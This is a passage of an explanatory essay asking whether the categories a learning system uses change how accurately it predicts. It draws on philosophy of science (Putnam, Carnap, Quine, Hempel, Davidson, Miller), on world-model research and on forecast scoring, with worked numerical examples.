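# Do a Learning System's Categories Affect How Accurately It Predicts?

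## What does it mean for a learning system to use categories?

A conceptual scheme is the set of objects, kinds and quantities that a person or machine uses to represent the world. The contents of one room can be represented as four chairs, thirty pieces of wood, or a very large number of atoms. Philosophers have argued since at least the middle of the twentieth century about whether choosing a scheme is more than choosing words. Machine learning has made part of that argument testable, because engineers now build systems that predict what happens next and can vary the categories those systems use. The dispute is over whether changing the categories changes how accurate the predictions are, or only how the system's knowledge is expressed.

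The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a world containing only three individuals, x1, x2 and x3. Most people would say it contains three objects. But in mereology, the theory of parts and wholes founded by the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, any two things have a sum, which is also an object. A mereologist therefore counts seven objects: the three individuals, the sum of each pair and the sum of all three. As Marvan (2016) explains in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, Putnam concluded that nothing about this world makes either count the right one, and that it makes no sense to ask how many objects there really are until somebody fixes a way of counting.

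The two counters' descriptions can be translated into each other even where they seem to disagree about an observation. Suppose that x1 is red all over, x2 is black all over, and x3 is also a single colour. The mereologist says that the world contains an object partly red and partly black, namely x1 + x2. The atomist, who counts only three objects, denies this. Marvan translates the mereologist's claim into the atomist's terms as the claim that there is a red object and a different object that is black. As long as every individual has one colour, the two claims are true in exactly the same circumstances. The counts can be translated too. In a world of n individuals, the mereologist counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects and can recover the atomist's number by counting only those that have no other object as a part. Marvan therefore treats the two descriptions as equal in predictive and explanatory power.

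Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, disputes that the seven-object count is just another way of talking, and charges Putnam with confusing languages and theories. A person can speak the mereologist's language, with its word for "part of", and still deny that sums exist. To reach seven objects, the mereologist has to add the postulate that any two objects have a sum, which Raatikainen regards as a substantial metaphysical claim. This may well be right, but the postulate makes no difference to what anyone will see in the three-individual world, so the counters can disagree about what exists and still make the same forecasts.

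Marvan draws on Putnam's own discussion for a difficulty that is closer to observation. Suppose a room contains a lamp with a detachable shade. The body with its bulb is already a lamp, and so is the body plus the shade, so a mereologist who counts every sum seems committed to two lamps where anyone can see there is one. One can reply that "lamp" needs a translation along with "object", but then the counters' agreement depends on having a translation for every term in which either of them makes a forecast, and the rule about 2ⁿ − 1 does not supply those translations.

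Putnam named the three-object language after Rudolf Carnap, because the example draws on Carnap's idea of a linguistic framework. In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* (1983, first printed in 1950), Carnap describes a framework as a system of ways of speaking about some sort of entity, with rules for their use. Inside a framework people ask internal questions, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, and answer them by observation or logic. Whether to talk of things (or numbers, or properties) at all is an external question. Carnap denied that it has a true or false answer and regarded it as a practical decision, which may depend on how efficient, fruitful and simple the framework is for some purpose. This view can be read in two ways. The choice of framework may make no factual difference, since frameworks are neither true nor false, or it may make a large difference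 when the purpose is prediction, since one framework may be more fruitful than another. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later questioned whether anyone can separate a scheme from the beliefs people state in it.

### Predictions and their score

The part of a learning system that matters here is its world model, which represents the state of the system's surroundings and predicts what follows. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability, which in a shortened notation is:

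$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Here *o* is what the system observes, *a* is its action, *r* is a reward, a prime marks the next moment, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The model's summary of its current situation is *s*, which it usually has to infer from past observations and actions. This summary is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses internally but that is not itself observed. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between representation, what the model holds about the present, and prediction, what it expects to follow an action.

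Zidan and colleagues argue that a world model need only keep what helps with prediction and control, and they warn against treating it as "a complete ontology of reality". Their example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which never reconstructs the positions it observes. It uses its internal state only to predict the reward, the value of a position and the choice of move, which was enough for superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

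A prediction here is a probability for each thing that might happen, so a single outcome rarely shows it to be right or wrong. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 80%, the loss is −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits, if it rains and −log₂ 0.2, about 2.32 bits, if it stays dry. If it rains on 80% of the days that get this forecast, the forecaster averages 0.72 bits a day. On the same days, a forecaster who always says 50% averages 1 bit, and an overconfident one who always says 95% averages 0.92. Nobody can average less than 0.72 bits without some way of telling the wet days from the dry ones in advance.

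In these terms, the atomist and the mereologist predict equally accurately. If the atomist gives probability 0.8 to finding a red object and a different black one, a mereologist who translates this faithfully gives 0.8 to finding an object that is partly red and partly black. If the prediction comes true, both have a log loss of 0.32 bits.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes it as abstract knowledge that narrows the learner's search among possible solutions. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 fits both doubling and adding one, then two, then three, so a learner might expect either 8 or 7 next, depending on its inductive bias. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is tested, as when a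 driving model trained on summer recordings is tested in snow.

### Where categories come in

The form of a learning system's input already divides up the world. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) built a small Pac-Man game on an eight-by-eight grid to study the choice of input form under controlled conditions. Each cell is in one of seven states: empty, wall, pellet, player, ghost, and two overlaps. Two of their four models received each two-by-two patch of cells as one of 7⁴ = 2,401 codes. The other two received the colours of the same four cells as twelve numbers. Both forms preserve everything the picture shows, but the models that received codes followed the game's rules for longer in 64-step simulations, with less training compute. Most of the difference in rule-following came from the ghosts, which move at random.

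The models differed in more than their input, so this result doesn't by itself show that one set of categories is better than another. The models given codes learned by minimizing log loss over the codes, while the models given colours learned to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The experiment therefore compares whole methods of prediction. The colour models also matched the probability of each ghost move better than one of the code models did. Parisot and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison on driving scenes in which continuous prediction did better, though the encodings there differed in visual fidelity.

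Designers can also build categories into the architecture. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes models that predict pixels, models that predict compact learned features, and structured models, whose predicted state consists of objects, relations, maps or symbolic variables. Some structured models use slots, which are separate vectors each meant to represent one object. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents a similar choice between explicit state variables and representations that the system learns.

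Categories can also enter a learning system through its labels. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, learns from images that people have sorted into ten classes, putting 7s with and without a crossbar in the same class.

Then there are categories that nobody supplied. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They did not tell it which reviews were favourable, yet one of its units tracked the writer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built methods of the time. When the researchers fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, positive text. (A later paper raised doubts about how much the unit matters to the network's predictions, with unclear results.)

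*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this case to illustrate a stricter definition than the one above. Under this definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as reading off a single unit, recovers a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. The paper adds conditions to rule out trivial successes. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same state from the input, as "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output, and as "causal" only if it accounts for some aspect of the network's output. The condition on the input is harder to meet than it sounds, because plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough direction for gender and another for the relation between a country and its capital. Finding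 those directions inside a network therefore does not show that the network learned them in this sense.

Li and colleagues also do not conclude from accuracy alone that a system has a world model, since a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table.

A system can also use categories in its reports, and these need not match the ones it uses internally. For example, two tic-tac-toe programs might both report their moves as squares. One looks for three in a row. The other numbers the squares, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, and looks for three numbers that sum to 15. Every line on this grid sums to 15, and no other three squares do, so the programs can play identical games, and their reports need not reveal which program is which. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a researcher may find a category in one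 part of a network's activity while the output depends entirely on another part.

### The expression view and the accuracy view

On the expression view, categories change only how knowledge is stated or stored, not how accurate predictions are. The argument for it starts from the two counters. Outcomes do not depend on vocabulary, a forecast in one scheme has a counterpart with the same probability in the other, and log loss depends only on that probability. If one system predicts better than another, a defender of this view will attribute the difference to something else, such as extra information or more training. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* comes close to this position in arguing that the choice among pixels, learned features and objects fixes the form of a representation "but not its capability", and that a 3D model can still be inaccurate.

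On the accuracy view, some categories lead to more accurate predictions than others. Its defenders start from actual learners, which have limited data and computing time and discard most of what reaches their sensors. A learner's categories affect which past cases it applies to a new one. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) grants that an ontology is, strictly, "in the mind of the beholder", but argues that things share properties however an observer organizes them: the laws of physics apply to all objects, and living things have a common evolutionary history. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groupings they think exist in nature. Categories that follow such shared properties would let a learner apply what it learned about one animal to another.

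Both positions are easy to caricature. The accuracy view does not require that there be one correct scheme. Nor does the expression view require any doubt about a world independent of minds; Marvan argues that Putnam's tolerance of rival descriptions sits comfortably with realism. The two sides differ over whether changing the categories, and nothing else, changes the loss. Much of the trouble lies in "nothing else", because people describe at least five different situations as a difference in categories:

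- Invertible recoding is a change of description that loses nothing and that someone could undo exactly. Swapping the colours of a Pac-Man patch for its code is an example.
- Coarsening merges cases that the old description told apart, so nobody can undo it. The main version of the Pac-Man game hides any pellet that lies under a ghost. A model that saw only the current frame could not tell whether the ghost will uncover a pellet or bare floor when it moves. (The models in the experiment saw up to fifteen frames, which can restore the difference.)
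- A learner may have few examples. If it represents a ghost as one kind of thing that can stand in any cell, a few moves by one ghost are evidence about all of them. If it represents each cell's colour separately, it may have to learn the same rule many times over.
- Computation may be limited. Seven states in each of 64 cells allow about 10⁵⁴ boards, most of them illegal. A table of what can follow each board would contain the same information as the rules of the game, and no computer could store it.
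- The system may face new questions. The two tic-tac-toe programs play alike until someone changes the winning total from 15 to 16. The program that adds numbers needs one new digit, while the program that looks for rows has no row to look for.

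## Can systems with different categories make the same predictions?

Suppose a system keeps track of two quantities, *u* and *v*, and has learned that each shrinks at its own rate. At every step *u* falls to 0.9 of its value and *v* falls to 0.5 of its value, and neither affects the other. A second system watches the same surroundings but has never used *u* or *v*. It keeps track of their sum, *x* = *u* + *v*, and their difference, *y* = *u* − *v*. To find its law, substitute *u* = (*x* + *y*)/2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*)/2:

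$$x' = 0.9u + 0.5v = 0.7x + 0.2y$$
$$y' = 0.9u - 0.5v = 0.2x + 0.7y$$

The two systems agree at every step, although someone comparing their laws might well think they described different worlds. In the first system, *u* and *v* change independently and only shrink towards zero. In the second, *x* and *y* affect each other, and *y* can grow. Starting from *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, it rises to 1.3 and then 1.37 before it begins to fall. That starting point is the same as *u* = 2 and *v* = 1. One step later, the first system has *u* = 1.8 and *v* = 0.5, which have a sum of 2.3 and a difference of 1.3. The second system's own law gives the same result, *x* = 2.3 and *y* = 1.3.

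The quantities *x* and *y* can be written as combinations of *u* and *v*, but this doesn't make *u* and *v* more fundamental, because *u* can also be written as half of *x* + *y*. Under either description, some pair of quantities changes independently. The second system can work this out from its own four coefficients, so the first system has no information that the second can't obtain.

### Recoding any state

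Huang (2026), in *SJEPA*, proves a general version of this. SJEPA is a design for a world model that predicts a compressed encoding of the future, instead of the future's pixels, and looks for a short equation governing how the encoding changes. Call what the model has observed *X*<sub>C</sub>, what it has to predict *X*<sub>T</sub>, and any further information about the step, such as the action taken, ε. An encoder *E* turns observations into states, and a law *F* takes each state to the next. Suppose the model is always right:

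$$E(X_T) = F(E(X_C), \varepsilon)$$

Now take any invertible recoding of the states, which mathematicians call a bijection. Write *h* for the recoding and *h*⁻¹ for the inverse that undoes it. (In the example, *h* turns the pair *u*, *v* into the pair *u* + *v*, *u* − *v*.) Define a new encoder and a new law:

$$\tilde{E} = h \circ E, \qquad \tilde{F}(\tilde{z}, \varepsilon) = h\big(F(h^{-1}(\tilde{z}), \varepsilon)\big)$$

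The new law converts the state back into the old terms, applies the old law, and converts the result into the new terms. Huang's proposition is that the new model is also always right, and the proof takes four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{F}(\tilde{E}(X_C), \varepsilon) &= h\big(F(h^{-1}(h(E(X_C))), \varepsilon)\big) \\
&= h\big(F(E(X_C), \varepsilon)\big) \\
&= h(E(X_T)) \\
&= \tilde{E}(X_T)
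\end{aligned}$$

The first line writes out the definitions. The second uses *h*⁻¹ to undo *h*. The third uses the assumption that the old model was right, and the fourth applies the definition of the new encoder. The only property of *h* the proof uses is that it has an inverse. Huang concludes that predictive coordinates are "non-identifiable", because success at prediction cannot single out one set of them.

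The proposition covers exact prediction, but the same construction works for probabilities. Relabeling the states doesn't change the probability of any group of them, so the two models have the same log loss on any event they both forecast, as the atomist and the mereologist do.

Changing the categories can change the length of the law. Suppose a positive quantity *z* halves at every step, and a system tracks *w* = 1/(1 + *z*) instead. The law for *z* is *z*′ = *z*/2, but the law for *w* is the longer *w*′ = 2*w*/(1 + *w*). Other recodings can be much worse. If someone numbered the Pac-Man boards in random order and represented each board by its number, the short rules of the game would become a table with no usable pattern. By Huang's argument, the table would still predict exactly as well as the rules.

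Huang prefers coordinates in which the laws are short, and tests that preference on a simulated pendulum. Huang adds that a law's length depends on which operations it may contain, how much each one counts toward the length, and the scale on which the coordinates are measured, so shortness isn't a property of the physical system. A designer has to settle all of these before asking which description is simpler, and Huang doesn't promise that the coordinates with the shortest laws will be physically meaningful.

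### Rival theories with the same observations

Huang's construction recodes a single model, so the original and the recoded version can always be translated into each other. Philosophers of science have asked whether theories can agree about every observation without being translations of each other. *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (Quine, 1975) begins with two theories that are translations. The second is made by swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. Both theories have the same observable consequences, because neither word appears in reports of observations. Yet they contradict each other, because they make incompatible claims about "electrons". Quine considered them one theory with two of its labels exchanged, and supposed that the man in the street would too.

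He later argued that people can remove any contradiction of this kind just as easily. As *The Intelligibility Objection against Underdetermination* (2012) reports, if one theory contains "everything is F", its rival contains "not everything is F", and the two agree about all observations, then F must be a theoretical term. Spelling F differently in one of the theories removes the contradiction.

Quine wanted to know whether our theory of the world must also have rivals that no reinterpretation of terms could reconcile with it. In 1975 he called this an open question. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, answers it for a large class of theories: all those that are consistent, whose axioms a computer could list, and that posit infinitely many theoretical entities. Most of physics qualifies if numbers count as theoretical entities. The construction goes like this:

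- Start with a theory T about things it calls numbers. Write T*, which makes the same claims about "numbers*" and adds that there are no numbers. T and T* contradict each other, but they are still easy to translate.
- Add ordinary arithmetic to T*, this time about "numbers**".
- Add the claim that no number** encodes a proof of a contradiction in the theory as it now stands. Call the result T′.

T′ has exactly the same observable content as T. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Johannesson uses an extension of that theorem to show that T′ nevertheless cannot be translated into T, because no reinterpretation of the terms of T′ turns all of its claims into theorems of T. T can be translated into T′, so T′ can express everything in T, but not the reverse.

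One may object that numbers** have no observable effects and that a scientist could delete them. Johannesson grants this, but also shows how to rewrite T′ so that its other claims depend on them. The result fully supports neither the expression view nor the accuracy view. T and T′ give the same forecasts, so systems can differ in their categories without differing in accuracy. But T′ is not just a rewording of T, so the expression view goes too far if it holds that equally accurate systems can differ only in how they express what they know.

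Norton (2003) objects more generally to arguments from equivalent theories. If a few pages are enough to show that two theories agree on every observation, the theories must be very similar in structure, and it becomes hard to rule out that they are the same theory stated in two ways. Johannesson's pair is an exception, but only because it includes unnecessary arithmetic. Norton also thinks the underdetermination thesis rests on a poor account of induction, because evidence can support one theory better than another even when both imply it.

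The philosopher Eli Hirsch treats the words "there is" like the respelled "electron", in a doctrine called quantifier variance. When the mereologist says that there is something partly red and partly black in the three-individual world, and the atomist denies it, Hirsch would say that both speak truly because they mean different things by "there is". In his view, neither meaning is closer to reality. He adds that most things exist whether or not anyone has a language, and that language only determines what people mean when they say that something exists.

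Theodore Sider has replied that one meaning of "there is" may fit the structure of the world better than the others. His reply, like Raatikainen's objection to the seven-object count, is about which ontology is better and gives no reason to expect a difference in log loss.

### Doing without theoretical terms

The equivalence can go further than exchanging one set of categories for another. Suppose that in the opening example only *x* is observable. One might think a good forecaster of *x* would still need *u* and *v* behind the scenes, since *x* by itself follows no fixed rule from one step to the next. But two successive values are enough:

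$$x'' = 1.4x' - 0.45x$$

From the successive values 3 and 2.3, this law predicts that the next value of *x* will be 1.4 × 2.3 − 0.45 × 3 = 1.87, the same value that *u* and *v* give. A system using this law forecasts *x* perfectly after two observations, even though it has no category for either hidden quantity.

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this sort of case into an argument about science in general. A theory uses terms for unobserved things to predict some observations from others. If the predictions are reliable, some law must connect the observations directly, so the theoretical terms are unnecessary. If the predictions are unreliable, the terms don't serve their purpose and are unnecessary anyway. Hempel's easiest example is specific gravity. The rule that wood floats and iron sinks fails for some heavy woods and for hollow iron spheres. The rule that a solid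 floats if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's is correct in both cases. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so one can replace the term with that quotient.

Most theoretical terms have no such definition, but two results show that scientists could still, in principle, drop them. The logician William Craig proved the first in 1953. It applies to any theory whose axioms and rules of proof a machine could check, however we divide its vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. For every such theory, there is another that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational theorems. Craig constructs it by going through the proofs in the original theory, picking out every theorem without theoretical terms, and making each one an axiom. To let a machine recognize the axioms, he writes each theorem as repetitions of itself joined by "and",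 where the number of repetitions identifies the proof to look up. The new theory has infinitely many axioms, and Craig remarked that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

The second result goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1929 proposed replacing theoretical terms with variables. A theory about electrons becomes the claim that some things, whatever they are, stand in certain relations to each other and to what people observe. This claim is called the theory's Ramsey sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), it has exactly the same observational consequences as the original theory. An observational conclusion doesn't contain the word "electron", so if it follows from the theory, it would follow equally from anything else that filled the electrons' place. It therefore follows from the claim that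 something fills that place. Hempel doubted that this removes theoretical entities, because the Ramsey sentence still asserts that things of the right sort exist, without naming them.

Hempel's main reply is that both results concern deduction. His example is a small theory of white phosphorus. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C. The theory makes no other claims. It contains no sufficient test for white phosphorus, since other things can show some of the five symptoms.

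Craig's method reduces this theory to logical truths, because no observation in it strictly implies any other. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five symptoms will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus, and will predict that it bursts into flame in a warm room. The chemist uses the term "white phosphorus" to infer the fire from the smell and the burns, and the theory that Craig's method produces doesn't support that inference. The Ramsey sentence doesn't support it either. It is true as long as there are two properties related in the right way to the symptoms and the flames, and two properties that nothing has would meet that condition.

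Hempel started a debate that was still going on in the 1970s. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela were among those who supported some version of the reply, and Herbert Bohnert and James Cornman were among its opponents. A defender of the expression view has a fairly good answer if forecasts are probabilities. Suppose the five symptoms make it 90% likely that a lump is white phosphorus, that white phosphorus always ignites, and that 10% of other lumps with these symptoms ignite. The chemist's probability of fire is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. A second forecaster with no concept of phosphorus could assign a probability of 0.91 to fire for any lump with these five symptoms, and would have the same log loss. "White phosphorus" is a latent variable here, and summing over a latent variable always gives probabilities for the observations alone.

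That answer works for a system that already has the 0.91. If nobody has heated a lump with these symptoms, the second forecaster has no way to get that number. The chemist gets it by combining what people learned about the symptoms from some samples with what they learned about ignition from others, which is possible because all the samples are classified as "white phosphorus". So Hempel's example shows how one forecaster could become accurate sooner, but I would not count it as a case where two finished forecasters with different categories must differ in accuracy.

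Hempel mentions only in passing another disadvantage of dropping theoretical terms, the loss of "heuristic fertility". The physicist Richard Feynman discussed this at more length in *The Character of Physical Law* (1965), where he pointed out that Newtonian gravity has at least three formulations. In one, bodies pull on each other across empty space. In another, there is a field whose value at each point depends on the values close by. In the third, a body takes the path that makes a quantity called the action as small as possible. All three give the same predictions, but Feynman thought them very different for guessing the next law, because each suggests different changes. He had built his own version of quantum mechanics from the third formulation.

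In the *u* and *v* example, suppose the world changes slightly so that *v* now falls to 0.6 of its value at each step. A scientist using *u* and *v* has to revise one number. A scientist using *x* and *y* has to change all four coefficients, to 0.75, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.75, and will not find the new law by revising them one at a time. Other changes can be easier to describe with *x* and *y*. If the law for *x* became 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* and the law for *y* stayed the same, the scientist using *u* and *v* would have to alter both rates and add two interactions. So descriptions that predict the old world equally accurately may differ in how quickly their users can learn to predict a new one.

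### Schemes that nobody can translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson doubted that there could be rival conceptual schemes at all. He identifies a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. In this sense, the atomist and the mereologist share a scheme, and so do the system that uses *u*, *v* and the one that uses *x*, *y*. If we can translate what someone tells us, any difference between us is either in wording or an ordinary disagreement about the facts. Davidson notes that people who describe supposedly alien schemes do so in their own language. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, used English to explain how Hopi differs from English.

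Davidson argues that we could have no grounds for calling something a scheme if we could not translate it. To recognize that a creature is speaking, we have to attribute fairly detailed beliefs and intentions to it, and it is hard to see how we could do that without being able to translate its words. He considers a possible counterexample in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He replies that we would need to know that the Saturnians were translating, and that if they told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them.

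*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* sets out Davidson's argument against the idea that an untranslatable scheme could fit the evidence. He argues that fitting all the evidence is the same as being true, and that we can make no sense of a language that is true but untranslatable. When only part of a language resists translation, Davidson argues that interpreters have to begin by assuming broad agreement with the speaker. Where they then find disagreement, nothing settles whether the speaker has a different concept or a different belief.

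Critics have concentrated on the partial case. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, replied in the 1980s that learning a language differs from translating it. A historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did without finding a modern phrase that can replace it in every sentence. Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. One of them might wrongly conclude from Davidson's argument that no concepts could be beyond their grasp. Davidson also set aside cases where translation works in only one direction, and Johannesson's T and T′ are such a case.

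Davidson's argument faces a more direct difficulty when applied to learning systems, because it takes speech as the evidence for a scheme, and a system's forecasts are evidence too. A network whose forecasts have a low log loss is keeping track of something, even if no one can put its internal states into words. Davidson might refuse to call those states concepts, but the forecasts would be just as accurate. For two systems to predict equally well, only the terms in which they make their forecasts need to be translatable. Whether separately trained networks can be translated into each other is an empirical question.

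### Conditions for the equivalence

Huang's proof requires that the recoding lose no information. Suppose a system keeps *x* and discards *y*. When *x* is 3, the next value is 2.3 if *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, but 1.9 if *u* = 1 and *v* = 2, so the system can't predict it from *x* alone. Storing the previous value of *x* solves the problem in this example, but past values don't always recover the discarded information. In the extreme case, an encoder maps every observation to the same point. Huang shows that this is an optimal solution if designers reward a model only for having a simple law that predicts its own encodings. The model then predicts its next state perfectly, but its encodings contain no information about the world.

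The proof also starts with a correct model, which a learner has to find from data. Someone who assumes that *u* and *v* change independently can work out both rates from a single step, while someone who uses *x* and *y* and allows for interactions needs two steps to find all four coefficients. After that their forecasts are identical, so the first learner has no advantage when data is unlimited. But a learner who assumes that *x* and *y* change independently will stay wrong however much data arrives, because no law of that form is true.

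The proposition also assumes unlimited computation. Huang's new law converts its input to the old categories, applies the old law, and converts the result back, and these conversions can take any amount of time. For the randomly numbered Pac-Man boards, they would require a list of 10⁵⁴ entries.

Finally, the set of questions has to stay fixed. Theories are equivalent relative to a list of observable terms, and Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out in 1991 that such lists grow as instruments improve. Suppose someone invents a meter that measures *v*. If *x* has just gone from 3 to 2.3, the system that uses *u* and *v* can calculate that *v* is now 0.5 and will next be 0.25. The system whose only law is *x*″ = 1.4*x*′ − 0.45*x* has predicted *x* just as well so far, but it will have to learn to predict the meter from new readings.

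## Does accuracy depend on which quantities are scored?

Translating a probability forecast into other terms doesn't change its log loss on any event. But many theories predict single numbers, and people usually judge these by how far they are from the true values. David Miller (1975) argued in *The accuracy of predictions* that translating two false theories into other terms can reverse which one is more accurate.

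Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives a small example, which Karl Popper had constructed with Miller's method. Let *p* and *q* be the velocities of two objects. Two hypotheses, H1 and H2, predict them, and both are wrong. H2 is closer on both counts, since it misses *p* by less and gets *q* exactly right. Now describe the same two objects with different quantities:

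$$a = q - 2p, \qquad b = 2q - 3p$$

| | *p* | *q* | Summed squared error | *a* | *b* | Summed squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | | 1 | 2 | |
| H1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.073 | 0.925 | 2.000 | 0.006 |
| H2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.800 | 1.700 | 0.130 |

H1 is now closer on both *a* and *b*. It overestimates both velocities, and since *a* and *b* each subtract a multiple of *p* from a multiple of *q*, its errors largely cancel. For *b* they cancel completely: 2 × 0.225 − 3 × 0.15 = 0. H2 is wrong about only one velocity, so nothing cancels that error, and one of the new quantities doubles it while the other triples it.

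It's tempting to say that *a* and *b* are contrived and the velocities are not. But solving the two equations for the velocities gives

$$p = b - 2a, \qquad q = 2b - 3a$$

which has exactly the same form. To someone brought up on *a* and *b*, the velocities would look like the contrived quantities. Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper, who thought science progressed from one false theory to a better one, wrote that one was tempted to say physics was "tottering". He was sure that it wasn't, but he knew of no general way to avoid the problem.

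The same reversal can happen when forecasts contain no numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it will be cold, rainy and windy, making one mistake. Another says it will be cold, dry and still, making three. Suppose weather is "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast is cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan, which is three mistakes. The second is cold, minnesotan and arizonan, which is one. Here too, each set of terms can be defined using the other, because weather is rainy exactly when it is hot and minnesotan or neither.

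Miller's argument shows that "more accurate" is incomplete unless someone specifies which quantities count and how to measure the errors. It does not show that one forecaster's conceptual scheme is better than another's, because it does not depend on the categories the forecasters use. A system that represents the objects only by *a* and *b* can convert its predictions into velocities before a judge scores them.

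### Replies to Miller

One reply is that some quantities are more natural than others, as David Lewis and other metaphysicians have argued. If hot, rainy and windy are genuine properties and minnesotan is not, we should count only mistakes about the genuine ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we may not know which ones are genuine, and then we cannot estimate which theory is closer to the truth. It suggests that causal relations might provide evidence of which properties are genuine.

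Even with that evidence, there could be too many natural quantities to settle which hypothesis is more accurate. Velocity is a natural physical quantity, but so is relative velocity, *q* − *p*, which determines whether two objects will collide. Its true value in the example is 1, and H1 predicts 1.075 while H2 predicts 0.9. A physicist who cares about collisions should therefore prefer H1, and this reason doesn't rely on a quantity as odd as *q* − 2*p*.

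Pavel Tichý, whose theory of closeness to truth was the target of the weather example, denied that the two weather languages are translations of each other. In his view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one change away from "hot, rainy and windy", while its supposed translation is three changes away from the supposed translation of the truth, so the two would be different possibilities. This removes the contradiction but creates serious problems. Classical mechanics can start from mass and position or from mass and momentum, and if Tichý is right, these versions seem to differ in meaning. Two groups of weather researchers using the different languages would also have no common standard for deciding who is closer to the truth, even though they were looking at the same sky.

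Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, accepts that closeness to truth is relative to a system of concepts and thinks Miller was wrong to demand anything else. He compares the demand to insisting that a distance be the same number in metres and in yards. The sensible procedure, he says, is to put both theories into one system and compare them there. That does give a consistent ranking. But the analogy misses what is troubling about Miller's case, because converting metres to yards multiplies every error by the same factor and can never change which of two guesses is closer. Miller's translations do change it, and Raclavský's procedure doesn't determine which system to use. (Miller and Miloš Taliga replied in 2008, and Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, accused them of misunderstanding him.)

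Others have tried to replace accuracy with something that translation can't affect. In *Truthlikeness, Translation, and Approximate Causal Explanation*, Barnes recalls his earlier proposal that science aims at knowledge, not merely truth. Whether a quantitative theory counts as knowledge depends mainly on whether a sound measurement procedure produced it, and restating the result in other quantities doesn't make the procedure less sound. He later added a second proposal, based on how close a theory comes to the correct causal explanation. The first proposal may preserve the idea of scientific progress, but it doesn't help much in ranking predictions. If equally sound procedures produced H1 and H2, it gives no reason to prefer either, and someone who has to act on one of them still needs to know how large its errors will be.

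A more modest reply is that practical purposes determine what to score. Suppose an epidemic reaches 400 cases a week, after one forecaster predicted 200 and another predicted 700. The first missed by 200 cases and the second by 300, but in relative terms the first was off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of only 1.75. A hospital that needs a bed for each patient may care about the number of cases, while an official watching for an outbreak may care more about the growth rate, which corresponds to the relative error. The forecasters' ranking reverses even though both scores use the same quantity, because relative error compares logarithms, and taking a logarithm stretches the low end of the scale more than the high end.

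Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found such reversals in real forecasts. They scored seven models' predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, using both the counts and the logarithm of the counts (after adding one, to deal with zeros). Their score generalizes absolute error to forecasts that give a range of values. The ranking of the models changed noticeably between the two scales, although a forecast that combined many models came first on both. On counts, the heaviest penalties went to forecasts that kept rising after a peak. Failing to foresee a rise from low numbers mattered more on the logarithmic scale. Bosse and colleagues recommend choosing a scale according to what the users of the forecasts care about.

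People who have a purpose in mind, as the hospital does, can use it to choose a score. Designers may train a general world model before anyone knows what it will be for, so purposes are less help there. The designers still have to choose a score, because training adjusts the model to reduce it. If a count is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5,050. If the error is measured on a logarithmic scale, the best forecast is 1,000. Two models trained on the same evidence, one on each scale, would therefore learn to give different answers.

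### Degrees of belief

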